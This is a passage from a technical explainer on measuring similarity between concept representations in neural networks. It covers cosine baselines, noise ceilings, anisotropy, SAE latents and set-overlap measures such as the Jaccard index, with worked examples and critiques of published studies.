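Suppose that, before this step, a latent's value is 4 on a quarter of the coffee tokens and −2 on the rest. Its activations are then 4 and 0, with an average of 1 over all the tokens. The original values average −0.5, so running the SAE on the average vector gives 0, even though the latent fires on a quarter of the tokens. With this type of SAE, a latent's activation on the average vector is never higher than its average activation on the individual vectors. Encoding the average vector tends to lose the latents that respond strongly to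 only some of the examples.

Averaging before or after projecting onto a fixed direction gives the same result. For SAE latents, it is safer to encode each activation vector first and then average the encodings, because an average vector may be unlike any vector the SAE was trained on.

### What cosine to expect from unrelated concepts

A cosine of 0 is the right benchmark for unrelated concepts only in some cases.

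| Vectors | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| Random directions in d dimensions | 0, with a typical spread of 1/√d |
| Perpendicular unit vectors plus a shared component of length c | c² / (c² + 1) |
| K equally distant concepts after centring | −1 / (K − 1) |
| Non-negative vectors with the units of one shuffled | √(S₁·S₂), where S is Treves–Rolls sparseness |

The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. If we rotate the coordinates so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. For d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the typical size is about 0.036, and a cosine of 0.1 would be nearly three times that. But 171 emotions form 14,535 pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would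 be about 0.15.

Activation vectors usually vary much more along some directions than others, which makes large cosines more common. For random vectors with the same covariance as the layer's activations, the spread of the cosines is about 1/√P, where P is the participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues from the previous section. If P is 25, the spread is 0.2, even in a layer with 768 neurons.

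Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, an image model. More pairs of latents had extreme cosines than random directions would have. Some pairs had cosines near −1 because they represented opposite poles of one property, so a strongly negative cosine can indicate a close relationship.

A component shared by all the concept vectors can make their cosine similarity high even when their other components are unrelated. Suppose each concept vector is the sum of a common vector of length c and its own unit vector, where the common vector and the unit vectors are all perpendicular to one another. The dot product of two concept vectors is c², and each has a squared length of c² + 1, so their cosine is c²/(c² + 1). This is 0.8 when c = 2 and 0.99 when c = 10.

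Centring subtracts the average of the concept vectors from each one, so the centred vectors add up to zero. If all K centred vectors have length L and the same cosine with one another, the squared length of their sum is K·L² + K(K − 1)·L²·cosine. Setting this to zero gives a cosine of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.2 for six emotions and −0.006 for 171. For two concepts the cosine is always −1, so coffee and tea centred on their joint average will look like "opposites" whatever the network has learned.

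If activations are never negative, the cosine between two raw mean vectors can't be negative either, and the value expected by chance is above zero. If we randomly shuffle the units in one vector, the expected cosine is the geometric mean of the two vectors' Treves–Rolls values. In the example above, these are 0.46 for coffee and 0.45 for tea, so shuffling gives a cosine of about 0.46 on average, compared with the actual 0.93. Averaging over more texts tends to spread activation over more units, which raises this baseline.

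### How sampling noise lowers a cosine

Even two averages for the same concept will differ if they come from different texts. Let μ be the true concept vector, d the number of dimensions, σ² the average variance of one unit across texts and n the number of texts in each sample. The expected dot product of two independent estimates is |μ|², because their errors are unrelated. Each estimate's expected squared length is larger, at |μ|² + dσ²/n, because errors add length. The expected cosine is therefore about:

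|μ|² / (|μ|² + dσ²/n)

The cosine between the mean activation vectors of two samples of coffee texts is a noise ceiling. If it is only 0.5, we cannot expect the mean vectors for coffee and tea to have a cosine near 1.

Suppose d = 768, σ = 1, |μ| = 3 and there are 100 coffee texts. Randomly splitting them into halves of 50 gives a noise term of 768/50 = 15.4 and an expected cosine between the halves of 9/24.4, or 0.37. For two full samples of 100 texts, the expected cosine would be 9/16.7 = 0.54. The researcher can also get 0.54 without knowing μ or σ, by applying 2r/(1 + r) to the split-half cosine r. With 1,000 texts per sample, the ceiling rises to 0.92.

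The ceiling can also be used to roughly correct an observed cosine. The expected cosine between two concepts' estimated vectors is their true cosine multiplied by the geometric mean of their ceilings, so dividing the observed cosine by that mean estimates the true one. If both ceilings are 0.54, an observed cosine of 0.43 between coffee and tea suggests a true value of about 0.8. The correction becomes unstable when the ceilings are low.

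Treating tokens as independent samples can make the noise look smaller than it is. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so n should usually be the number of texts. Using raw means in the split-half test can also understate the noise, because the large offset they share can bring the ceiling close to 1 even if the part specific to coffee is mostly noise. The baseline should therefore be subtracted before the test.

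Noise can also raise the cosine between two directions estimated with the same contrast texts. Suppose the true coffee and tea directions are perpendicular and each has a length of 3. The researcher uses 100 texts for each topic and the same 100 contrast texts for both. The error in the contrast average then enters both estimates and adds 7.68 to their expected dot product. The estimates have squared lengths of about 24.4, so the expected cosine is 0.32 instead of 0. Using separate contrast texts for each concept removes this bias.

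Hollowell had enough stories to keep sampling noise small, and resampled them 1,000 times to measure the remaining noise. The study also set minimum differences before analysing the new models. It would treat a difference in the cosine between neighbouring emotions as more than resampling noise only if it exceeded 0.03.

### A few dimensions can dominate the cosine

Shared offsets are a problem in language models. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine between activation vectors for random words in unrelated sentences. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Researchers call vectors anisotropic when they favour some directions over others, as these do. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a seemingly high cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word makes those uses less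 alike than an average pair of random words.

Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine between random words from each cosine. This moves the baseline to zero but doesn't correct the scale. Suppose two concept vectors share an offset of length 2 and their own unit-length parts have a cosine of 0.5. Their raw cosine is (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9 and the baseline is 0.8, so subtraction gives 0.1. Dividing that by 1 − 0.8, the largest difference possible, recovers 0.5. Centring the vectors before taking the cosine avoids the problem.

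Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that most of the anisotropy came from very few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate each dimension's share. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine between random tokens. In one layer of XLNet, another language model, a single dimension accounted for more than 99%.

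A large constant in one dimension would raise all the cosines but might leave their order much the same. Timkey and van Schijndel removed these dimensions and recalculated the cosines to check whether the dimensions also determined which tokens looked similar. After they removed three dimensions from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. For layer 11 of BERT, removing one dimension reduced this figure to 5%. The static word vectors of Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems, did not have this problem.

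The dominant dimensions often responded to full stops and to the first position in a text. If coffee texts are shorter than legal texts, the first position makes up a larger share of their tokens, and the averages may differ for that reason alone. Averaging from the 50th token onward, as in the emotion studies, excludes the first position but not the full stops.

These dimensions also affected the models' predictions much less than they affected the cosines. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the last layer's dominant dimensions to zero barely changed the predicted words. A high cosine could therefore reflect a similarity that has little effect on the model's predictions.

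Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections to cosine similarity. They averaged each word's activation vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosines for 4,577 word pairs with human similarity ratings. Subtracting the mean vector helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it doesn't reduce a dimension's large variance. Standardising each dimension, which also divides it by its standard deviation, worked best. After standardisation, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, although earlier research had suggested that later layers represent word meaning poorly.

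GPT-2, BERT and XLNet are old models, and newer ones may have a different number of dominant dimensions. Researchers can easily check this by listing the largest terms in the sum that gives the cosine. If two or three terms make up most of it, they should report how the cosine changes without them.

Other biases can survive such corrections. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of common words, compared with human judgements. The cosine between "coffee" and a rare word like "ristretto" could therefore partly reflect how often each word occurs.

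### Changing the coordinates changes the cosine

Standardising the dimensions changes the cosine because it rescales each coordinate. This raises the question of whether the original scales had any special meaning.

In some models, the cosine similarity between two vectors depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each entry. Suppose a recommendation system predicts how much a user will like a film from the dot product of a user vector and a film vector. Two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first entry of every film vector by 3 and divide the first entry of every user vector by 3, all the predictions stay the same, but the film vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If we instead divide the original film entries by 3 and multiply the user entries by 3, the cosine is −0.8.

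Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that one common way of training linear models does not determine this scaling. In one case, an equally valid scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another common training method, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, fixes the scaling, but not necessarily to one that gives the most meaningful similarities. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

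*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes a related argument about a language model's final layer. The model's probability for each possible next word depends on the dot product of its final activation vector and that word's output vector. We can stretch or skew all the output vectors and apply a compensating change to the activation vectors without changing any probability. The training objective therefore gives no reason to prefer ordinary cosines over cosines in the transformed coordinates.

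One solution is to choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female, so the directions for language and gender should have a cosine similarity of 0. Under some assumptions, a researcher can find suitable coordinates by "whitening" the output vectors, which rescales and mixes the dimensions so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance across the vocabulary.

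*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found that, after whitening, words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative cosines. Groups of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", also gave nearly perpendicular directions, as did random output vectors from an untrained model. Near-zero cosines after whitening are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. These results do not refute the argument that ordinary cosines depend on the choice of coordinates.

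The importance of that argument depends on where in the network the vectors come from. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) contrasts attention heads with the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Inside an attention head, the dot products of query and key vectors determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. In ordinary attention, a matching change to the queries can cancel any invertible change to the keys, so the cosine between two keys is not a property of the function the model computes. These changes don't affect the residual stream, the source of most concept vectors, so they give no reason to reject cosines there.

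Coordinates also matter when researchers compare a difference-in-means direction with the weights of a linear classifier (a probe). Suppose coffee raises neuron 1's mean activation by one standard deviation and leaves neuron 2's unchanged, but the two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 within each group of texts. The difference in means is (1, 0). The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting neuron 2 cancels much of the noise in neuron 1. The cosine between these directions is 0.74, although both are correct, because the difference in means describes how the average activation changes while the classifier weights describe how best to detect coffee. Yao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of vector also transform differently when the coordinates change, so comparing them requires a stated choice of geometry.

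### What emotion vectors show

The best evidence from emotion vectors comes from comparing them with human ratings, which come from outside the model. Hollowell found the direction along which the 171 vectors varied most. For the 45 emotions that had ratings, he compared each emotion's position on that direction with its valence, or how pleasant people rated it. The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six Gemma 2 models, compared with 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direction of second-greatest variation matched ratings of arousal, or how intense an emotion is, less consistently, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.67.

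A result based only on cosines between the vectors is harder to interpret. Hollowell sorted the emotions into ten families with a clustering algorithm. Between seven and eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours by cosine belonged to its own family. But the algorithm formed the families from the same vectors, so neighbours would often share a family whatever the vectors represented.

Even the match with human ratings does not require much processing by the model. Hollowell also built emotion vectors without running any of the models' layers, using only their embedding tables, which store one fixed vector per token. After the same cleaning step, these vectors correlated with the valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51. Part of the structure therefore comes from the words in the stories.

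Different models can use different coordinates, so their vectors can't be compared directly, and cosine similarity is undefined between vectors with different numbers of dimensions. Hollowell instead fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to another's, using four fifths of the emotions. For the typical remaining emotion, the mapped vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 170. This shows that the models arrange the emotions in closely related ways. But the test also worked on the embedding-table vectors, and all the models received the same stories, so the result does not show that they process emotions similarly.

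Other studies use cosines in different ways:

- *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) ranked images by the cosine between their activations and an emotion vector. The top images generally showed the right emotion, which directly tests whether the vector is useful for detection.
- *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compared valence directions in different layers of the same model. A high cosine suggests that the layers share a direction, but a low one is ambiguous, because a later layer could represent valence equally well in different coordinates.
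- *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) centred its emotion vectors before looking for the main directions of variation. The average cosine between centred vectors of equal length must be slightly negative, so a small negative value would not show that two emotions are opposites.

### Concepts that the average does not show

A mean vector can miss a concept that changes how much a unit's activation varies but not its average. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on texts that are not about coffee, +3 on half of the coffee texts and −3 on the other half. The difference in means is 0 because both groups average 0, but the activation's absolute value detects coffee perfectly. This could happen if the coffee texts include two subgroups with opposite effects on the neuron, such as hot and iced coffee. If every neuron behaved this way, the estimated coffee direction would contain only noise,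 and its cosine with any other direction would be meaningless.

Two concepts can also have identical mean activations but no activation values in common. For example, a unit's activation might be 1 on every coffee text, 0 on half of the tea texts and 2 on the other half. If every unit followed this pattern, the two mean vectors would have a cosine of 1, even though the activation of any single unit would be enough to distinguish coffee texts from tea texts without error.

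Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure such differences by comparing the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept. Their score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For k concepts, it takes the entropy H of an equal mixture of the distributions and subtracts the average entropy of the separate ones:

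JSD = H(mixture) − average of H(each concept)

distance = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the coffee and tea example, the mixture takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives 1.5 bits of entropy. Coffee alone has 0 bits and tea alone has 1, for an average of 0.5. The divergence is the difference, 1 bit, so the distance is also 1. Unit A, which fires on 90% of coffee texts and 2% of others, has a distance of 0.83 if we count only whether it fires.

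The researchers averaged this distance over all units in a layer of Gemma 2 2B and in two SAEs, using five labelled data sets.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SAE with 65,000 latents | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

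On this measure, SAE latents separate the concepts better than neurons do, and the larger SAE separates them better than the smaller one. Fereidouni and colleagues also plotted individual units that responded to several news topics. Some units had almost identical activation distributions across topics, while others had distributions that barely overlapped. A method that records only whether a unit is active for each topic would not distinguish between these units.

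The size of the SAEs' advantage is less certain. The score is 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one concept, even if the unit fired on only one token. Large SAEs tend to have more rarely firing latents, which could raise their average. Distributions estimated from a few firings also tend to look more different than they really are. Shuffling the concept labels and recalculating the score would show how much of the advantage comes from latents having so few firings.

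Several directions can also represent a concept together even if each has a low cosine with it. Suppose a concept vector is an equal sum of four perpendicular SAE directions. Its cosine with each is 0.5, although together they reproduce it exactly. With 16 directions, each cosine would be 0.25. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) therefore tests whether a non-negative combination of a few SAE directions can reproduce a concept direction learned from labels. It also compares the directions' angles and their activations on real inputs, and argues that no single measure is sufficient.

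### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Two concepts can be statistically dependent even when their directions have a cosine of 0. In the earlier example, neurons 1 and 2 are perpendicular by definition, yet their activations have a correlation of 0.9. Coffee and breakfast could also have perpendicular directions and still appear in many of the same texts.

Changing a model's activations along one concept's direction can also affect another concept, even when the cosine similarity between the two directions is zero. Suppose the coffee direction is (1, 0) and the tea direction is (0, 1), but a later neuron detects tea by calculating 0.6 × the first entry + 0.8 × the second. Adding one unit of the coffee direction raises this neuron's tea signal by 0.6. The signal would stay the same only if the coffee direction were perpendicular to the weights the neuron uses to detect tea.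 Park and colleagues prove a version of this for a model's final layer, where adding a vector can change one concept's probability without affecting another's only if the vector is perpendicular to the other concept's direction among the output vectors.

Normalisation also connects perpendicular directions, because many language models rescale each activation vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. If a vector has length 4 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 3, the total length becomes 5. Rescaling then leaves everything in the original vector 20% weaker than it would be without the addition, including concepts perpendicular to the one we added.

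Small overlaps can also add up. In 768 dimensions, a unit vector in a random direction typically has a projection of about 0.036, in magnitude, onto another random direction. If 100 unrelated concepts are active at once, each with a strength of 1, their projections partly cancel, but the total is still typically about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36 in magnitude. This could cause a false positive in a detector for a weakly active concept.

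## Overlap between the sets of units active for two concepts

A researcher can also compare coffee and tea by listing the units active for each and measuring how much the two lists overlap. The formulas are the same as for scoring a unit against labels, but the sets contain units instead of texts. "Half of the coffee units are also tea units" is easier to picture than a cosine of 0.5 between average activations, but its meaning depends on how the researcher chose the units.

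### Choosing the sets

Here are the average activations of five invented units on texts about coffee, tea and other topics.

| Unit | Coffee texts | Tea texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| I | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Researchers commonly use one of these rules:

- **All units above a threshold.** With a threshold of 0.5, the coffee set is F, G, H and I, and the tea set is F, G, H and J. They share three of the five units that appear in either set, or 60%.
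- **The k units with the highest average activation.** With k = 2, both sets are F and G, so the overlap is 100%.
- **The k most selective units.** If we rank units by how far their average exceeds their average on other texts, the top two are H and I for coffee, and J and H for tea. They share one unit of three, or 33%.

The threshold rule finds every unit that responds to a topic. Ranking by average activation favours units like F and G, which respond strongly to almost any text, so it can make unrelated topics look alike. Ranking by selectivity removes those units, but the measured overlap then depends on k. For coffee and tea, the selective sets overlap by 0% when k = 1, 33% when k = 2 and 50% when k = 3.

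The overlap also depends on the contrast texts. Suppose a researcher uses tea texts as the contrast for coffee and coffee texts as the contrast for tea. A unit with a higher average on coffee than on tea cannot also have a higher average on tea than on coffee, so the two sets of selective units cannot overlap, whatever the network has learned.

### Four measures of overlap

Let a and b be the sizes of the two sets and c the number of units they share. The table gives each measure for two cases. In the first, sets of 40 and 60 units share 20 units. In the second, a set of 20 units lies inside a set of 200.

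| Measure | Formula | 40 and 60, sharing 20 | 20 inside 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | c / (a + b − c) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Dice coefficient | 2c / (a + b) | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Overlap coefficient | c / (smaller of a and b) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Binary cosine | c / √(a·b) | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The Jaccard index can't exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. Sets of 20 and 200 units therefore score at most 0.1, even when one contains the other. This matters when a narrow concept, such as espresso, activates far fewer units than a broad one, such as drinks. The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever the larger set contains the smaller one, but it is unstable for tiny sets. If one set has a single unit, the coefficient can only be 0 or 1.

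When the sets are the same size, as they always are with a fixed k, the last three measures all equal c/k. The Jaccard index is then c/(2k − c), which is lower but ranks pairs of concepts in the same order. The choice of measure therefore affects the ranking only when set sizes differ.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose each unit belongs to the coffee set with probability p and, independently, to the tea set with probability q. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that the expected Jaccard index is:

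p·q / (p + q − p·q)

The numerator is the probability that a unit belongs to both sets, and the denominator is the probability that it belongs to at least one. When both densities equal p, the formula simplifies to p / (2 − p).

| Share of units in each set | Expected Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

A Jaccard index of 0.18 is about 35 times the chance level if each set contains 1% of the units, but no better than chance if each contains 30%. Ecologists have had the same problem when using the index to test whether two species tend to live in the same places. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* points out that their standard null model gives an expected index of 0.33 for unrelated species, which is correct only if each species occupies half of the sites.

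If the researcher fixes the set sizes in advance, the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability of each possible overlap. For a layer with N units, the probability that random sets of sizes a and b share exactly c units is:

C(a, c) · C(N − a, b − c) / C(N, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula is the number of ways to pick b units with exactly c of them in the first set, divided by the number of ways to pick any b units. The average overlap is a·b/N. For two sets of 100 units in a layer of 10,000, the average is one shared unit, and the chance of sharing five or more is about 0.3%.

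An overlap can be statistically significant and still be tiny. For example, two sets of 100 units that share five have a Jaccard index of only 0.026. A p-value also doesn't give a useful scale for comparing pairs of concepts. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends a log odds ratio, which compares the odds that a unit active for coffee is also active for tea with the odds that a unit inactive for coffee is active for tea.

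In a layer of 100 units, two sets of 50 that share 25 have a Jaccard index of 1/3, and so do two sets of 10 that share 5. The odds ratio is 1, the chance level, for the larger sets and (5 × 85) / (5 × 5) = 17 for the smaller ones. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. When Mainali and colleagues reanalysed a study of plants on 16 Tuscan islands, the relationship they found between an island's isolation and the stability of its plant life was the opposite of what the Jaccard index had suggested.

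The odds ratio also has a weakness when the units are SAE latents, because it depends on how many units are in neither set. Adding 900 latents that never fire would raise the odds ratio in the second case from 17 to 197 without changing the response to either concept. Researchers should leave such latents out of N, which would also make the hypergeometric test stricter.

A more serious problem is that these calculations treat every unit as equally likely to be in a set. Suppose 50 latents in an SAE of 10,000 fire on every text, and each topic also activates a random 50 of the others. Any two topics will then share just over 50 of their 100 latents on average, with a Jaccard index of about 0.34. The expected overlap under the hypergeometric test is only one latent, so the test would give a highly significant result even for unrelated topics such as coffee and constitutional law.

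The overlap between unrelated topics is a better baseline because it includes latents that fire regardless of topic. If coffee and tea have a Jaccard index of 0.40 and unrelated topics average 0.34, most of the overlap is unrelated to drinks.

### Expert neurons and human judgements

Some of the best evidence that overlap can capture similarity in meaning comes from sets of selective units. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concepts that people consider similar share more "expert neurons". The method, called ExpertLens in a later version of the paper, builds on *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), which found, for example, that "chair" in the sense of a seat shared many of its top neurons with "table" (an overlap of 0.458).

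To find the experts for a concept such as "cat", Fedzechkina and colleagues used a language model to write 400 sentences containing the concept and took 1,000 sentences from the sets for other concepts. They scored every neuron by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and kept those that scored above a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. A neuron with random activations would score about 0.29, the share of sentences that contain the concept, so even the lowest threshold is well above chance.

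They then calculated the Jaccard index between expert sets for 1,000 pairs of words whose similarity people had rated. With a threshold of 0.5, the index's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.70 in the 70-million-parameter version of the language model Pythia, 0.77 in the 1-billion and 0.79 in the 12-billion. The agreement between people was 0.84. Cosine similarities between the models' vectors for single words had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the ratings.

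This comparison does not show that overlap is a better measure than cosine similarity, because the researchers found very similar correlations when they replaced the Jaccard index with the cosine between two concepts' lists of AUPRC scores for every neuron. The data used probably matter more than the choice of measure. Each expert set was based on 400 sentences and on neurons throughout the model, while each word vector came from one word in the final layer, where a few dimensions can dominate the cosine. A fairer comparison would use the cosine between centred averages over the same sentences.

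The expert sets were also reliable. In a pilot study with GPT-2, Fedzechkina and colleagues repeated the search eight times for each concept, using different random sentences each time. Sets for the same concept had a Jaccard index of about 0.8, which is a practical upper limit on the overlap to expect between two different concepts. Stricter thresholds weakened the match with human ratings, especially in the smallest model, because many of its expert sets were so small that they shared no neurons.

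The researchers also looked for hierarchies. In the largest model, 42% of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". When they paired "animal" with other groups of related concepts, such as items of clothing, the average was 8%. Across ten categories, the overlap ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports when the category matched the group, and from 3% to 15% when it didn't.

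Shared vocabulary could explain part of these results. Sentences about dogs and cats both tend to mention pets, fur and animals, so a neuron that detects the word "pet" could become an expert for both. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested for a similar problem in a study of neuron overlap between 46 tasks. The tasks formed four clusters, and those in the same cluster often had similarly worded prompts. The researchers therefore used a regression to model the overlap between each pair of tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether the tasks belonged to the same cognitive domain. They concluded that prompt similarity did not account for the clusters. A similar regression here would show how much of the match with human ratings remains after accounting for the words in the sentences.

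### When a small change replaces many latents

Bolik and colleagues found that the overlap between sets of active SAE latents was essentially uncorrelated with human judgements of how typical an item is of its category, even though latents are usually more selective than neurons. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The researchers placed each word in the sentence "This is a …", recorded all the latents active on the word, and calculated the Jaccard index between the category's set and each member's set. In Google's small model Gemma 3 270M, the correlations between this index and human typicality ratings varied around zero for most categories.

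Overlap did better at separating categories, such as birds from furniture, but no better than the cosine between the model's activation vectors. The Jaccard index also followed those cosines more closely than it followed human judgements.

These results don't contradict those of Fedzechkina and colleagues. Ranking birds by typicality requires much finer distinctions than recognising that a cat is more like a dog than like a daffodil. Cosine similarity also failed to match typicality ratings in earlier work, so the problem is not specific to comparing sets. Bolik and colleagues also used one short sentence per word instead of 400, and counted every active latent instead of only selective ones.

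Their experiment with added adjectives, as in "yellow shovel", shows how unstable the sets can be even when the object stays the same. Across 200 sequences of phrases, typically 20% to 60% of the latents active for the plain noun were no longer active after adjectives were added. If the same number of new latents replaced them, the Jaccard index of the two sets would range from 0.67 to 0.25.

Much of this loss may be a threshold effect. An SAE computes a raw value for each latent, then sets weak or negative values to zero. Among the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% had a raw value near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. In middle layers, about 60% of all the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. Measuring overlap between sets of active latents doesn't distinguish a latent that falls just below the threshold from one that the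 new context strongly suppresses.

Feature absorption is unlikely to be the main cause, because Bolik and colleagues found broadly the same losses in SAEs designed to reduce absorption. In SAEs that allow a fixed number of latents per token, some loss is unavoidable because every new latent replaces an old one.

### Matching latents by when they fire

Researchers also use the Jaccard index to match latents from two SAEs. They run both SAEs on the same text and compare the set of tokens on which a latent from one SAE fires with the set for a latent from the other. These sets contain tokens instead of units, but chance overlap is just as important. Two studies from 2026 show the difference a baseline makes.

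Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced an SAE in which each latent's direction uses only a few of the layer's dimensions, 7 of 512 in the most restricted version. To test whether this SAE found different latents from a standard one, Mendoza-Smith compared firing patterns and called a latent "novel" if its Jaccard index with every latent in the standard SAE was below 0.1. Comparing the directions by cosine would have been misleading, because a direction confined to 7 dimensions has a cosine of at most √(7/512), or about 0.12, with one spread evenly over all 512.

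By this definition, 85% of the latents in the most restricted version were novel. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because rare latents seldom overlap much with anything. For each latent, Mendoza-Smith drew random sets of as many tokens as the latent was active on, and 97% of these sets also counted as novel. The real latents therefore matched the standard SAE's latents more often than expected by chance. (Mendoza-Smith states the opposite in the main text, but the appendix gives these figures.) In a second baseline, which compared two standard SAEs trained from different random seeds, 68% of latents were still novel.

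| Dimensions per latent | Novel latents | Random sets with the same firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 85% | 97% |
| 200 | 60% | 100% |

With 7 dimensions per latent, the new SAE differed more from a standard SAE than two standard SAEs with different seeds differed from each other. With 50 dimensions, the novel share was 68%, the same as between seeds, so there is no evidence that the design made a difference. The seed baseline comes from a single pair of SAEs, so the gap between 60% and 68% is only weak evidence of a real difference.

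Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, drew a much bolder conclusion without such a baseline. They compared Pythia with Mamba, a language model that compresses all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, they found the best match for each of 12,288 Mamba latents among 32,768 Pythia latents. The best matches had Jaccard indices from 0.234 to 0.411. They classified the 99.98% of Mamba latents that scored above 0.35 as "aligned" and took this as support for the idea that different networks learn the same concepts.

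The cut-off of 0.35 was based on the observed range, so meeting it doesn't show that a match is good. If two latents fire equally often, a Jaccard index of 0.35 means that only 52% of each one's firings coincide with the other's, and even an index of 0.411 means only 58%. Taking the best of 32,768 candidates also raises the score, and the paper doesn't report the firing rates needed to calculate the chance level.

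Latents that fire often could produce the same result without any shared concepts. If one Pythia latent fired on every token, its Jaccard index with any Mamba latent would equal the Mamba latent's firing rate. Mamba latents that each fired on about 40% of tokens would then all appear "aligned" with it. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the study cannot rule it out.

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their categories only describe the observed data and that future work should establish a null distribution. One way would be to shift each Pythia latent's firings along the text by a large random number of tokens, which preserves its firing rate, and then search for the best matches again. Without a null distribution, the scores do not show that the two models learned the same concepts. They can still help rank Mamba latents and identify unusual ones to inspect, such as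 the lowest-scoring latent, which fired on slashes in web addresses.

### The same text in different languages

Translations are a good test of overlap, because the meaning stays nearly the same while the words change. In 2025, Anthropic reported that English, French and Chinese share features, which are units similar to SAE latents, inside its Claude models. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and listed every feature active anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated the Jaccard index between the feature sets of a paragraph and its translation. Their baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages, which accounts for features that fire on almost any text.

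Overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were much more specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

In a closer study of one task, the overlap depended on whether the researchers counted active features or only the most influential ones. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each of the three languages and examined 27 features from groups that seemed to be multilingual. Of these, 20 (74%) were active in all three languages, but only 10 (37%) were among the features with the most influence on the answer in all three.

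Karne (2026) used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, to separate the effect of script from that of language. Converting between the alphabets follows fixed rules, so the two versions of a text have the same words but give the model different input. Across languages, scripts and wordings, the sets of latents active for the same content had a Jaccard index of up to 0.57, compared with 0.13 for a random baseline. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.57 means that they share about 73% of their latents, and 0.13 means that they share about 23%.

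Differences in set size can hide similarities between languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* studied a model built for more than 70 languages and counted the latents active per token on translations of the same sentences. Even without the two most extreme languages, the average count differed across languages by a factor of about 2.4. If the sets for two whole sentences differed in size by that factor, their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.42, even if one set contained the other, so a low index would not mean that the model represents the sentences' meanings differently.

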